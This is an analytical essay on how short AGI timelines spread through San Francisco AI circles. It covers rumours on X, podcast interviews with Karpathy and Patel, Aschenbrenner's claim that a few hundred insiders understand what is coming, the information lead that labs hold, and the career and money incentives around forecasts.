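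Nobody has measured residents' AGI timelines before and after they moved in, so the effect of the houses on belief is unknown. Researchers could study it by asking everyone on a house's waiting list for the probability of AGI by several dates, then asking again a year later and comparing those who got a room with those still waiting. The comparison would be most informative if the house assigned rooms by lottery, because a manager who picks the residents may prefer people who already talk as if AGI were close.

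## Podcasts and X

Few people who follow AI will ever live at AGI House or attend one of Grace's dinners, but anyone can read what lab staff post on X and hear them on podcasts. Forecasts often circulate between the two. A researcher hints on X that something big is coming, or names a year. A podcast host or a large account repeats it, followers discuss it as news, and the host asks the next guest about it. If the guest agrees, listeners have heard the same claim from several people, all of whom may have got it from the first post.

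### January 2025: rumors of superintelligence at OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI said it was testing o3, the newest of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The same month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025), OpenAI researcher Stephen McAleer posted that he kind of missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". Taken literally, the post meant that OpenAI now knew how, though he may have been joking.

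Outsiders tried to work out what OpenAI's staff had seen. In mid-January, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous AI writer, wrote that they had become "suddenly weirdly, almost euphorically, optimistic on Twitter". His explanation was that reasoning models can produce the data needed to train better reasoning models, which can then produce better data. He compared the gains up to o3 with the steadily climbing ratings of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and thought OpenAI "may have" reached the point where its next models could take over AI research. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reports that his post fueled rumors that the company had already secretly achieved AGI.

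That rumor went further than Branwen had. He based his argument partly on the improvement between models and partly on the tone of employees' posts. Outsiders could check only the improvement, at least roughly.

The news site Axios then reported that a leading AI company would soon announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents". BGR, a technology site, repeated the story, including its claim that Altman would brief US officials behind closed doors on January 30. Axios also said that several OpenAI employees had been telling friends they were "both jazzed and spooked by recent progress". Fortune (2025) noted that the sources apparently came from the government and the AI companies, and found "more than a whiff of hype" in the story. Readers heard about the employees' excitement only through friends and unnamed sources, so they could not tell what anyone had seen.

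People at OpenAI also tried to calm the excitement. On Friday, January 17, Noam Brown, who works on its reasoning models, complained of "lots of vague AI hype" and wrote that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. On Monday Altman posted that "Twitter hype is out of control again". He wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and he told followers to cut their expectations "100x".

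Altman denied only that AGI already existed or would arrive in February. He did not take back his statement that OpenAI knew how to build it, so his denial gave people who expected AGI in 2027 no reason to change their minds.

The hints were not necessarily marketing, since lab employees usually can't publish confidential results and their mood may be all they feel free to share. But the author of a hint risks very little, because it contains no date or definition that could later prove wrong. McAleer's post, for example, would fit equally well if superintelligence arrived in 2026 or 2040.

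The critic Ed Zitron also blamed the press, telling reporters to stop printing everything Altman says "like it's truth" (VentureBeat, 2025). The same article describes the hype as having reached a "fever pitch".

### Dwarkesh Patel's own forecast

Dwarkesh Patel interviews many of the people whose forecasts the scene discusses. His guests have included Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, and in April 2025 he announced *AI 2027* on his podcast in an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it with others. A host who regularly talks to such guests could easily come to share their timelines.

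Two months later he published a case for longer timelines. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel writes that he spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show by cleaning up transcripts, choosing clips and co-writing essays. He scored them five out of ten. His main complaint was that the models, unlike his human editors, did not improve with practice. A model could pick up his taste during a session but lost it when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong.

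The missing ability is called continual learning, and its absence led Patel to disagree with two recent guests, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic. Bricken had argued that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would then disappear. The two researchers also expected that by the end of 2026 an AI could do someone's taxes, including searching their email for receipts. Patel gave even odds that an AI could do this for his small business by 2028, and that one could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

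These dates are late only by the scene's standards. Patel called superintelligence in 2028 "totally plausible" and admitted that he was forecasting "a pretty wild world" fairly soon. He also thought AGI would probably come either this decade or much later. Much of AI's recent progress had come from increasing the computing power used in training more than fourfold a year, and he argued that this could not continue past 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and money. After that, he thought, the yearly chance of AGI would fall sharply.

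Patel has since moved in the other direction, and by November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030. In 2025, at least, he said he had changed his mind because of his own experience with the models, and his new view was further from what his guests from Anthropic had told him.

Not all believers accepted that experience as evidence. Daniel Miessler, a writer who expects AGI before 2028, replied in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* that Patel had a "skill issue", and that the limits he described exist only for people who aren't fully using the technology. Miessler may be right, and Patel could have tested this by having a more expert user try the same tasks. But believers can give the same answer to anyone disappointed by AI, much as they can dismiss that person's view as cope.

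### October 2025: Karpathy says a decade

Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving. On October 17, 2025, Patel released an interview with him, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. People in the industry had been calling 2025 the "year of agents", meaning AI that carries out tasks by itself. Karpathy had answered that this would be the *decade* of agents, and Patel began by asking him why.

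Karpathy said there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry". He used agents such as Claude and Codex every day and found them extremely impressive, but thought they could not yet do the work of an employee or an intern. They could not remember what someone told them, were poor at operating a computer, and lacked intelligence in other ways. He thought these problems would take about a decade to solve.

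Patel asked Karpathy why not one year, and why not 50. Karpathy replied that he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of watching people in AI make predictions. One of his examples was his own project at OpenAI, an early attempt to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He said it came far too soon, because the agent first needed the kind of understanding that language models later provided.

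Karpathy's years at Tesla had also taught him to distrust demonstrations. A system that works 90% of the time has reached what he calls the first nine of reliability. Getting to 99% takes about as much work again, and so does getting from there to 99.9%. He recalled that his team got through two or three nines in roughly five years. If agents improve in the same way, an impressive demonstration may come years before a product that people can trust. Patel objected that language models already have much of the general understanding that self-driving engineers had to build from scratch. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that understanding came without extra work.

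Some of the reaction on X was dramatic. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes Prithvir Jhaveri, who runs a prediction-markets company: "If this Karpathy interview doesn't pop the AI bubble, nothing will." John Coogan, who hosts the tech podcast TBPN, wrote that the tech community was "experiencing whiplash". Weeks earlier, another of Patel's guests, the AI pioneer Richard Sutton, had called language models a "dead end".

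Karpathy's claims became slightly stronger as others repeated them. He had said AGI was "about a decade" away, which Roytburg reported as "at least" a decade. Roytburg also quoted his remark that the industry was pretending its results were amazing when "it's slop" as part of his verdict on progress in general, but Karpathy was discussing AI-written code when he said it. He had been building a small chatbot from scratch, and the models kept trying to replace his unusual design with the standard one.

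Investors seem to have been calmer than the people posting. The entrepreneur Danielle Fong wrote that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia were "barely sweating", and that "narrative bubbles pop more easily than market bubbles". Mowshowitz quotes her post in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a long commentary on the interview. The evidence of alarm is anecdotal, because it consists of posts that writers chose to quote, probably because they were striking. It doesn't show how many people changed their forecasts or whether X's ranking system helped the gloomiest posts spread.

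### "5-10X pessimistic"

The day after the interview, Karpathy wrote on X that his timelines were "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with those at "your neighborhood SF AI house party" or in your Twitter feed, but still quite optimistic compared with those of a growing number of "AI deniers and skeptics." In another post, he wrote that ten years should count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI."

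Taken literally, the comparison means that people at these parties expect AGI in one or two years. Mowshowitz did the arithmetic and concluded that "those house parties must be crazy". The people he followed on X mostly expected it in four to ten years. Both men were reading X in the same month, so whom each followed may partly explain the difference.

Even the best-known forecasters of early AGI predicted later dates than Karpathy's partygoers. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) reports that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to 2029, and that his co-author Eli Lifland's was about 2032. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed to the *AI 2027* timelines forecast and had predicted slower progress than the other contributors. Yet one of its forecasters, Dan Schwarz, thought his own view was closer to the partygoers' than to Karpathy's. Karpathy's remark is therefore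 good evidence of how he saw the people around him, but the number in it was part of a joke, not a measurement of what they believed.

### A decade as bad news

Skeptics quickly cited the interview as support for their view. In *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, Miessler (2025) describes many people saying that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, was right, and that anyone expecting AGI within a few years had "just lost the war". Coogan named Yann LeCun, another critic of language models, and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who now looked good. Mowshowitz objected that forecasters look good when events bear out their predictions, not when another person agrees with them.

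Miessler kept his date by using a different definition of AGI. Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. Miessler's forecast is about when companies start replacing knowledge workers, and he thinks a product built around a flawed model can replace them, since it only has to beat the less capable half of the workforce. Both forecasts could come true, because they are about different events. Miessler's definition makes his forecast easier to meet, but he says he has used it since 2023, which would mean he didn't invent it to escape Karpathy's argument.

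Karpathy expected AI to keep advancing at about its past pace, and economic growth to stay around 2% a year even after AGI. Mowshowitz disagreed. He thought AI was already speeding up AI research, so the next ten years could hardly resemble the last ten. He also thought people were drawing too much comfort from the ten-year forecast for AGI. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found it strange that the "anti hype" position was now AGI in one decade, and thought a decade might be too little time to prepare.

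Other readers placed Karpathy between the camps. Understanding AI described his frustration with both extremes, and the newsletter Newcomer distinguished his message from those of Marcus and Zitron. Karpathy said he sounded pessimistic only because so much of what he saw on Twitter made no sense to him, which he attributed partly to fundraising.

A ten-year forecast did not always sound skeptical. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", though it could take longer. Three thousand days is a little over eight years, and both Coogan and Mowshowitz took him to mean about ten. Mowshowitz thought Altman was right to treat a decade as very little time, but many people heard roughly the same number from Karpathy as a delay. They compared it with the much earlier arrival dates they had heard since Altman's forecast, and perhaps with what they expected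 an OpenAI founder to say.

If those listeners had started from the surveys, they would have thought the forecast was early. A decade from the interview is 2035, twelve years before the 50% date of 2047 in the latest AI Impacts survey available at the time. Many people instead took the forecast as bad news, which suggests that short timelines had become the norm in the circles where the interview spread. Their reaction doesn't show whether those circles had good reasons for expecting AGI so soon.

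### Room for dissent

Karpathy's forecast does not seem to have hurt his reputation. Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, called the interview "extremely high signal" the next day, and Newcomer described Karpathy as one of the most respected AI researchers. Willison was still quoting him in June 2026. By then Karpathy was writing that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap", a much more favorable view of AI coding than he had given Patel, though he did not include a new date for AGI.

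He was unusually well placed to disagree because he had helped found OpenAI, no longer worked at a lab, and was running his own education company. A junior engineer who said "ten years" over lunch would have neither that protection nor a two-hour interview in which to explain. Still, the way he was treated shows that the community does not punish every doubt.

Patel's audience also seems to want to hear doubts. In March 2026, a list of the top posts on his site had his essay on longer timelines first and the Karpathy interview second. He has interviewed Sutton, who thinks language models are the wrong approach, at length, and he argued Sutton's side when he interviewed Karpathy. Still, Patel wrote in 2025 that some of his guests put AGI two years away and others 20, so even those with longer timelines expected it well within a working life.

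Doubts can travel around the loop too. In June, Patel made the lack of continual learning his main objection, and in October Karpathy listed continual learning among the abilities that agents lack. Both used the models heavily, so they may well have noticed the flaw separately, but a listener can't be sure.

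## The claim that a few hundred insiders understand what is coming

Someone who hears one podcast guest predict AGI in three years and another predict it in ten can't easily judge between them, and may decide to trust whoever works closer to the models. Aschenbrenner (2024) gave the best-known reason for doing so in *Situational Awareness*, the essay that made its title a term of praise. He wrote that "perhaps a few hundred people", mostly in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was about to happen, and he counted himself among them.

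He wrote that people had called this group crazy a few years earlier, but that its members "trusted the trendlines" and so correctly predicted the advances that followed. He said it "remains to be seen" whether they were also right about the next few years, and in the last chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he admitted that he had almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong.

### The argument behind the claim

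Aschenbrenner doesn't spell out why so few people should see what everyone else misses. An argument that would support his claim has four steps:

1. Lab staff use unreleased models and see internal results.
2. These show where AI is heading.
3. People outside the labs have neither.
4. Outsiders' doubts about AGI therefore deserve little weight.

The argument conflates three advantages that insiders might have. They might have private information, such as test results from a model nobody else has tried. They might be more skilled with the newest tools because they use them all day. Or they might have better judgment about what the evidence means for the next ten years. A test pilot knows how a new aircraft handles, but may be no better than anyone else at forecasting the airline industry. Similarly, lab staff could have a great deal of information and skill without the judgment that would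 justify ignoring everyone else.

Aschenbrenner claims to rely on very little private information. He notes in the essay that everything in it comes from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip". He wrote that situational awareness on AI "isn't actually that hard", and he reached his forecast by extending public trends. By his estimate, the computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, or tenfold together, and turning chatbots into agents that use tools would add further gains.

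If that is true, outsiders can have it too. They can also accept his trends and still doubt that they lead to an automated AI researcher by 2027. The frontier labs together employed thousands of people in 2024, so a count of a few hundred must leave out most of their staff, many of whom had access to the same models. The few hundred would then have to differ mainly in their judgment, which is the hardest of the three advantages to demonstrate.

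### How far ahead the labs are

Lab employees do know things that other people don't. *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post by Buck Shlegeris and Anders on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, tries to estimate how much. Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, asked himself how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as informative as a job at a frontier lab. He guessed 2.5 months, similar to the median view of the lab staff he had asked.

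Shlegeris is an unusually well-connected outsider who often talks to lab researchers and hears rumors, so ordinary readers are presumably further behind. He was also estimating how useful information is for making AI go well, rather than for predicting AGI. In his view, the most important things employees know concern how companies train models to behave safely, followed by what the newest models can do.

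Labs have sometimes had a much longer lead. OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. It kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months, from November 2023 or earlier until September 2024. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. Six weeks later, on April 7, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks. From then on, outsiders knew roughly what it could do, but most couldn't use it, and when Shlegeris wrote his post Anthropic had no plans to release it.

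The secrecy around o1 shows that outsiders can be badly misled. In mid-2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public had for free. She added that this gives people time to prepare for advanced AI (Willison, 2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* concluded that no major leap was imminent, and Gary Marcus took her remark as confirmation that progress had plateaued. Within months OpenAI released o1, which was much better than earlier models in some areas.

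Murati may have thought the early versions of o1 were not yet good enough to count. Either way, an insider who ignored the talk of a plateau that summer would have been right, and so would a reader of Aschenbrenner's essay who did the same. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists among the essay's forecasts that models would do more processing while producing an answer, as o1 does.

Private information can also favor longer timelines. Buck and Anders think OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that training agents by trial and error on tasks with many steps, a promising method, would not be enough for massive gains. Even the people who built ChatGPT seem to have been surprised by its success. Insiders also know mostly about their own company, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was much better than most employees of American labs seem to have expected.

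Outsiders don't stay ignorant for long either. Some test models before release, although miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that the length of their access is often not public. Competition has also pushed labs to release models soon after finishing them. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The developers of the open-weight models may be further behind in know-how than that gap suggests, because they probably trained their models partly on the output of closed ones.

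Seeing new models a few months early can't explain a disagreement of two decades. In the spring of 2026, when the LEAP experts put AGI at 2050, o1 had been public for a year and a half. If people doubted Aschenbrenner in 2024 only because they hadn't seen such models, the dispute should have ended once they had. Many forecasters moved their dates earlier, but plenty of them still disagree with him.

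The labs' private information may matter more from now on, because much of it concerns how far AI is speeding up AI research. In his newsletter *Import AI 443*, Anthropic's Jack Clark (2026) argues that the world needs more indicators of this, and that governments may have to force companies to talk about it. Outsiders can't fully check METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up, because of the company's redactions. Insiders don't have a settled answer either. Clark says that efforts to measure the automation of AI research are at a very early stage, and reports a lot of disagreement about how fast it might go.

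Shlegeris expects that a company whose own AI puts it clearly ahead would feel less pressure to release its best models, so the information gap could widen. Faster progress would also make a gap of the same length matter more. If progress runs at twice its old speed, someone 2.5 months behind has missed as much as someone five months behind would have missed before.

### Skill with the newest tools

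By 2026 people in the scene were describing the gap as a difference in how people used AI. On January 25 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose posted on X that he had "never seen such a yawning inside/outside gap". He wrote that people in San Francisco were putting swarms of AI agents in charge of their lives and consulting chatbots before every decision. In a second post he worried that, because of strict corporate IT policies, a generation of knowledge workers would never fully catch up.

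He was partly joking, but the gap he described comes from access and habit, and people can close it. Roose is not a software engineer, yet he had recently used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build an article-saving app in about two hours. An office worker whose employer blocks such tools could presumably do the same at home.

In April, Andrej Karpathy wrote on X of "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". He thought many people had based their view of AI on the free version of ChatGPT, while those who paid for the best coding agents and used them professionally had watched them solve problems that would normally take days or weeks. In his view, the two groups were talking past each other, though both were describing something real. OpenAI's free voice mode could get a silly question wrong while its best coding model spent an hour successfully restructuring an entire code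 base. Willison (2026) points out that the voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model, which gives April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff.

Karpathy's remark is a good reason to discount some doubts. A skeptic who has tried only the free chatbot and argues that AI can't write a working program is wrong, and could find that out by subscribing to a paid version for a month.

He gives two reasons for AI's rapid progress in coding. A computer can check automatically whether a program passes its tests, which gives developers a clear signal to train on, and business customers will pay for help with coding. Writing is much harder to grade automatically, and answers to ordinary requests for advice have improved less. Engineers who expect every profession to change as quickly as their own may be generalizing from the work at which AI is improving fastest.

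Nor does heavy use lead everyone to the same date. Karpathy was a daily user of agents when he gave his ten-year forecast.

Axios' *The three realities of AI*, published days after Karpathy's April post, divides people into power users, doubters and resisters. Power users run agents around the clock, and doubters still think of AI as glitchy chatbots. Resisters understand AI and think they know where it is going, but "want no part of it". Some of them may reject it because they expect AGI soon. The scheme has no obvious place for a heavy user with longer timelines, such as Dwarkesh Patel in 2025.

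Axios also cites an Anthropic report that found experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. Practice probably explains part of this, but people who get good results early are also more likely to keep using the tools and become experienced.

### Knowing the models and forecasting the world

Showing that insiders have better judgment would require comparing their forecasts with those of outsiders who had the same information. Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the record of people who underestimated AI. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best models' scores rose from about 5% to 50% in roughly a year, far above the range that professional forecasters had given in August 2021. The professionals were much too cautious, but to show that the few hundred insiders were better, he would need their forecasts for the same test.

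His own predictions fit the idea that expertise in AI only partly carries over to other fields. Dubach finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, whose decisions are harder to predict.

Lab staff may also know less than other people about how the public will respond to AI. In March 2026 Abram Brown, a columnist for The Information, wrote that Silicon Valley is more enthusiastic about AI than the rest of the world. He thinks even the smartest people in tech tend to be blind to life outside it, and expects consumers to adopt AI more slowly than the industry does. As one example, he cites the publisher Hachette, which canceled a novel's American release on suspicion that AI had written part of it. This is one columnist's opinion, and it has little bearing on what AI will be able to do by 2030. It matters more for forecasts of how soon AI will replace workers,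 because that depends partly on whether customers and employers want it to.

The insiders' agreement is also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Fortune (2025) spoke to more than a dozen of Aschenbrenner's friends, former colleagues and acquaintances, along with investors and other industry insiders, and repeatedly heard that he had seized on ideas already gaining momentum in the labs. Aschenbrenner thanks Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, Patel and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, among others, for "formative discussions". If Douglas agrees with the essay, his agreement isn't a fully independent second opinion.

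### How the claim deals with critics

The claim flatters people who accept it. Aschenbrenner doesn't name most of the few hundred, and the only obvious qualification is seeing what is coming, so a reader he persuades can feel they have joined a small and important group. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, he tells readers that the people trying to keep things from falling apart are "you and your buddies and their buddies".

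The claim also discounts criticism in advance. A lab researcher who has full access to the models but expects AGI in 2045 would not have situational awareness in Aschenbrenner's sense. Everyone who has it agrees that AGI is close only because the term excludes anyone who disagrees. He accuses mainstream pundits of "willful blindness" and calls accelerationists "dilettantes" who deny AGI in order to deny its risks. But he also gives long arguments that a critic can examine, unlike someone who merely repeats the line about a few hundred people.

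This claim attributes doubt to ignorance, whereas calling doubt "cope" attributes it to fear. The charge of ignorance is better because critics can ask what they are missing. If it is a public result or a better tool, they can examine it. If it is confidential, they can reasonably keep their current forecast and wait, since the labs' best-documented secrets so far have come out within a year.

### Small groups that were right early

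Small groups of insiders have sometimes been right when nearly everyone else was wrong or unaware. Aschenbrenner compares his few hundred to Leo Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, physicists who worked on the atomic bomb. He also quotes James Chadwick, who recalled realizing in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was "not only possible" but inevitable, and having nobody to talk to about it. People outside the secret research who doubted the bomb that year were wrong because they lacked information. Speakers at the Curve have made a similar comparison with people who took Covid seriously early.

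Insiders have also been confidently wrong. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped create some of the first AI programs, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years. His failure shows that people who build a technology don't necessarily know where it will be in twenty years. It doesn't show that the labs are wrong, because they have a long record of measured progress and Simon had nothing like it.

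The physicists of 1941 could support their belief by calculating how much uranium a bomb would need, and other physicists with the data could check the calculations. The few hundred insiders could do something similar by publishing precise, dated forecasts while the relevant models are still secret, and having equally skilled outsiders answer the same questions.

A better test would be to give skeptical forecasters several months of confidential access to a lab's unreleased models and internal results, with training in how to use them. If their predicted dates for AGI moved close to the staff's, information and skill would explain most of the gap. If the skeptics kept their dates and the staff predicted the next few years more accurately, that would be evidence that the staff have better judgment, which Aschenbrenner's claim depends on.

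## What short timelines gain and what doubt costs in jobs, money and standing

Lab staff may forecast AI better than outsiders because they work closer to the models, but their income also depends on the expectation that AI will keep improving. Anyone who relies on their forecasts should want to know how far the scene rewards people for expecting AGI soon, and whether it penalizes those who voice doubts. Jobs, shares, investment, grants and attention all matter here, though most of them reward something slightly different from predicting an early date.

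### When pursuing AGI was a career risk

Believers in AGI were once the ones penalized. Sam Altman recalls that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort. Dyos (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder* that Altman called the pursuit of AGI in those days "cancelable", meaning that it could ruin a career.

DeepMind's history supports Altman's account, though founders often remember their early days as lonelier than they were. Jasmine Sun described that history in a June 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. Around 2010, the founders had no product or business plan, and venture capitalists would not back them. They were running out of money when Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund invested millions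 of dollars in them, largely because he believed AGI was possible.

By 2024 investors were competing for such people. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI that May to start Safe Superintelligence, and Dyos reports that the company raised $1 billion within three months of its founding. The investors may have been backing Sutskever's record rather than a prediction that AGI would arrive soon, since a year later he told Dwarkesh Patel that human-level learning was five to 20 years away.

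The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI can't have taken up the idea of AGI for money or status, because at the time it left them with less of both. But for someone who joined a lab in 2025, believing in AGI also helps her career, so an observer can't tell whether the belief or the career incentive came first.

### Hiring for the mission

Through its "AGI focus" value, OpenAI told applicants that they would have to care about AGI. Anthropic has asked candidates on its application forms why they want to work there, and has said that it values the answer highly. Questions like this select for commitment to a mission, and a candidate who expects AGI in 2045 could answer them well. Someone who thinks AGI is a marketing term would find them harder, and they give anyone who wants the job a reason to sound more convinced than they are.

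If the screening is meant to select for belief, it is far from perfect. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that some coworkers were not "believers in AGI".

The prospect of a lab job can also influence people who haven't applied yet. A close friend of Sun's, a computer science PhD student at Berkeley, told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to graduate early to work at AI labs and had chosen dissertation topics that would appeal to the labs. This is one student's estimate of one cohort, and students have always chosen topics with employers in mind. But a student who spends three years on a problem because a lab cares about it will probably come to see the field somewhat as the lab does.

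Sun has also watched independent writers and policy advocates leave for the labs. She thinks nobody can do credible journalism or policy advocacy while working for a lab, because readers will correctly treat the work as marketing or lobbying. If she is right, the public loses a potential critic of the labs' forecasts each time a lab hires one of these people, even if their opinions don't change.

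### Equity as insurance

Many young workers in Silicon Valley told Sun they wanted jobs at AI labs because they feared being trapped in a "permanent underclass" once AI does most work. They believed only people who own part of a frontier lab would have any economic power by then. Sun calls the phrase an edgy joke in many ways and says most people don't literally believe in one, but she takes it seriously because she has heard in enough private conversations that the fear behind it affects where people choose to work.

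People can want shares in a lab without having short timelines. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will make her skills worthless within ten years. Lab shares would probably be worth the most in that case, so they would insure her against losing her income. It makes sense for her to want them even if she thinks her career will probably be fine, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. The rush to the labs is therefore weaker evidence of belief in imminent AGI than it looks.

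Once she owns the shares, she has a motive to believe AGI is near. If most of her savings are in the company, news that AGI is decades away would be bad for her, so she may judge the evidence for it more harshly. But the shares also give her a reason to be accurate in private, because if she overestimates the company, she may keep stock she should have sold. Their price also depends on more than AGI. A lab that sells a lot of coding software could make its staff rich without building AGI by anyone's definition.

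### Karpathy's fundraising explanation

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy told Patel that he kept seeing very fast timelines that were wrong. "A lot of it is honestly just fundraising," he said, then softened this to "may be fundraising" and added that some people were turning attention into money on the internet. He wanted forecasts to be better calibrated partly because governments might act on them.

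Karpathy was talking about the posts in his Twitter feed, and he named no company. Understanding AI interpreted the remark more narrowly, reporting that he thinks the need to raise money has led AI leaders to make unrealistic promises. That may well be his view, but he gave no example of a lab that had changed its predicted date for AGI to please investors.

Reputable people also made wrong predictions throughout Karpathy's career in AI. His career began before the labs were raising billions, so researchers could evidently be too optimistic without investors' influence.

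A start-up founder interviewed by Field and colleagues described the financial pressure differently. Many researchers think mainly about superintelligence, the founder said, but the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must manage investors' expectations and show growing revenue. The founder's argument was that labs therefore can't afford to keep their best models to themselves. Ten of the 25 interviews contained some version of it.

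If the founder is right, investors reward sales at least as much as predictions about AGI. A chief executive who promised AGI for 2027 would also have to explain to the same investors in 2028 why it hadn't arrived, if it hadn't. A vague claim that AGI is close carries no such risk. Fundraising may therefore encourage vague claims more than it encourages early forecasts.

Fundraising also explains what executives say in public better than it explains what engineers think. The lab researchers who spoke to Sun off the record had no investors to impress, and most of them still expected mass job losses, though they may have picked up that expectation from their employers' publicity.

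### Grants and fellowships

Charitable funders give money away rather than raise it, and at least one large funder has paid people who argued against short timelines. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major backer of AI safety research, held an essay contest in 2023 to test its own views on AI. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to an essay that used interest rates to argue that financial markets did not expect AI to transform the economy within 30 years.

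A funder can put researchers with long timelines at a disadvantage even without asking applicants what they believe. If its staff expect AGI in 2029, they will see almost no value in a project that produces results in 2035, and they will prefer a three-month fellowship to a five-year doctorate. A researcher who expects AGI in 2050 can still get funding by proposing something quick, but work that makes sense only on her timeline, such as training a generation of students, may go unfunded.

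Sun thinks technical safety researchers are well supported, financially and socially. She worries more about people who take AI seriously and work in journalism, policy or academia, where pay is lower and there is less of a professional community.

### Attention

Predicting that AGI will arrive soon can be lucrative, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's career shows. After publishing an essay predicting AGI by about 2027, he started an investment fund named after the essay, which managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. His investors were betting on AI's effect on share prices, so the fund can make them money even if his date is wrong.

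Doubt can attract attention too. Patel's case for longer timelines became the top post on his site, and Karpathy's ten-year forecast "sent shockwaves through the tech world", according to Fortune (2025). Karpathy's forecast drew attention because it was surprising from a founding member of OpenAI, and the same forecast from an unknown lecturer would have surprised nobody. Doubters therefore benefit from this attention if they are already famous, while an unknown writer probably gains more from predicting that the world will change by 2028.

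### "Doomer" and the penalty for caution

Sun has described "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. When Qureshi asked her about this, she said she was thinking mostly of venture capitalists and start-up founders, who still make up most of the tech industry. She added that the label hurts less at the AI labs because many of the people it describes work there. She said it is not unusual for a lab researcher to put the chance that AI kills everyone at around 10%.

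Among the start-up crowd, people gain standing by building something disruptive and boasting about it, which Sun calls "vice signaling". Her examples include Mechanize, which advertises the automation of all human labor, and Cluely, whose slogan was "cheat on everything". She thinks this fashion steers impressionable young people away from careers in safety by making caution look like a lack of ambition. Technical safety work has kept its prestige among researchers, she says, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI's dangers. Safety work also helps the labs commercially, since a model that doesn't do what its users want is hard to sell.

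Calling someone a doomer penalizes them for caution, not for doubting that AGI is near. Accelerationists call Daniel Kokotajlo a doomer because he expects AGI very soon and wants a pause. An engineer who expects AGI in 2060 and wants to build it faster would not be called one. In the circles Sun describes, the label is applied most to people who expect AGI soon and fear what it will do.

Wanting to avoid being called a doomer could shorten or lengthen people's forecasts. A founder might say that AGI is close and will be wonderful, or that it is far off and there is no need to worry. Both answers are safe in front of an investor who dislikes talk of catastrophe.

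### Respected people with later dates

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has high standing in the scene despite his long timeline. In April 2025 he told Patel that AI able to replace any remote worker would probably arrive around 2045, some 15 years later than the dates common in the scene. Mechanize launched that same month with money from prominent investors, including Patel and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Sun uses the company as an example of what the scene finds cool. The investment suggests that these backers cared more about what Erdil wanted to build than about his timeline.

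Anthropic hired Karpathy in May 2026, seven months after he said AGI was about a decade away, so his forecast clearly did not disqualify him. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) called the hire a major coup for the company. He joined the group that carries out the largest training runs, to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training. In the 2025 interview he had also said that he was outside the frontier labs by choice, because he felt he could help there but wouldn't uniquely improve anything, and thought he could do more good in education.

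However, he may have changed his mind before Anthropic hired him. He had described himself as being in a "state of AI psychosis" since December, when he began pushing the newest models as hard as he could. His hiring shows that a lab will take on a famous researcher despite his ten-year forecast, but not that it would welcome someone who kept repeating that forecast at meetings.

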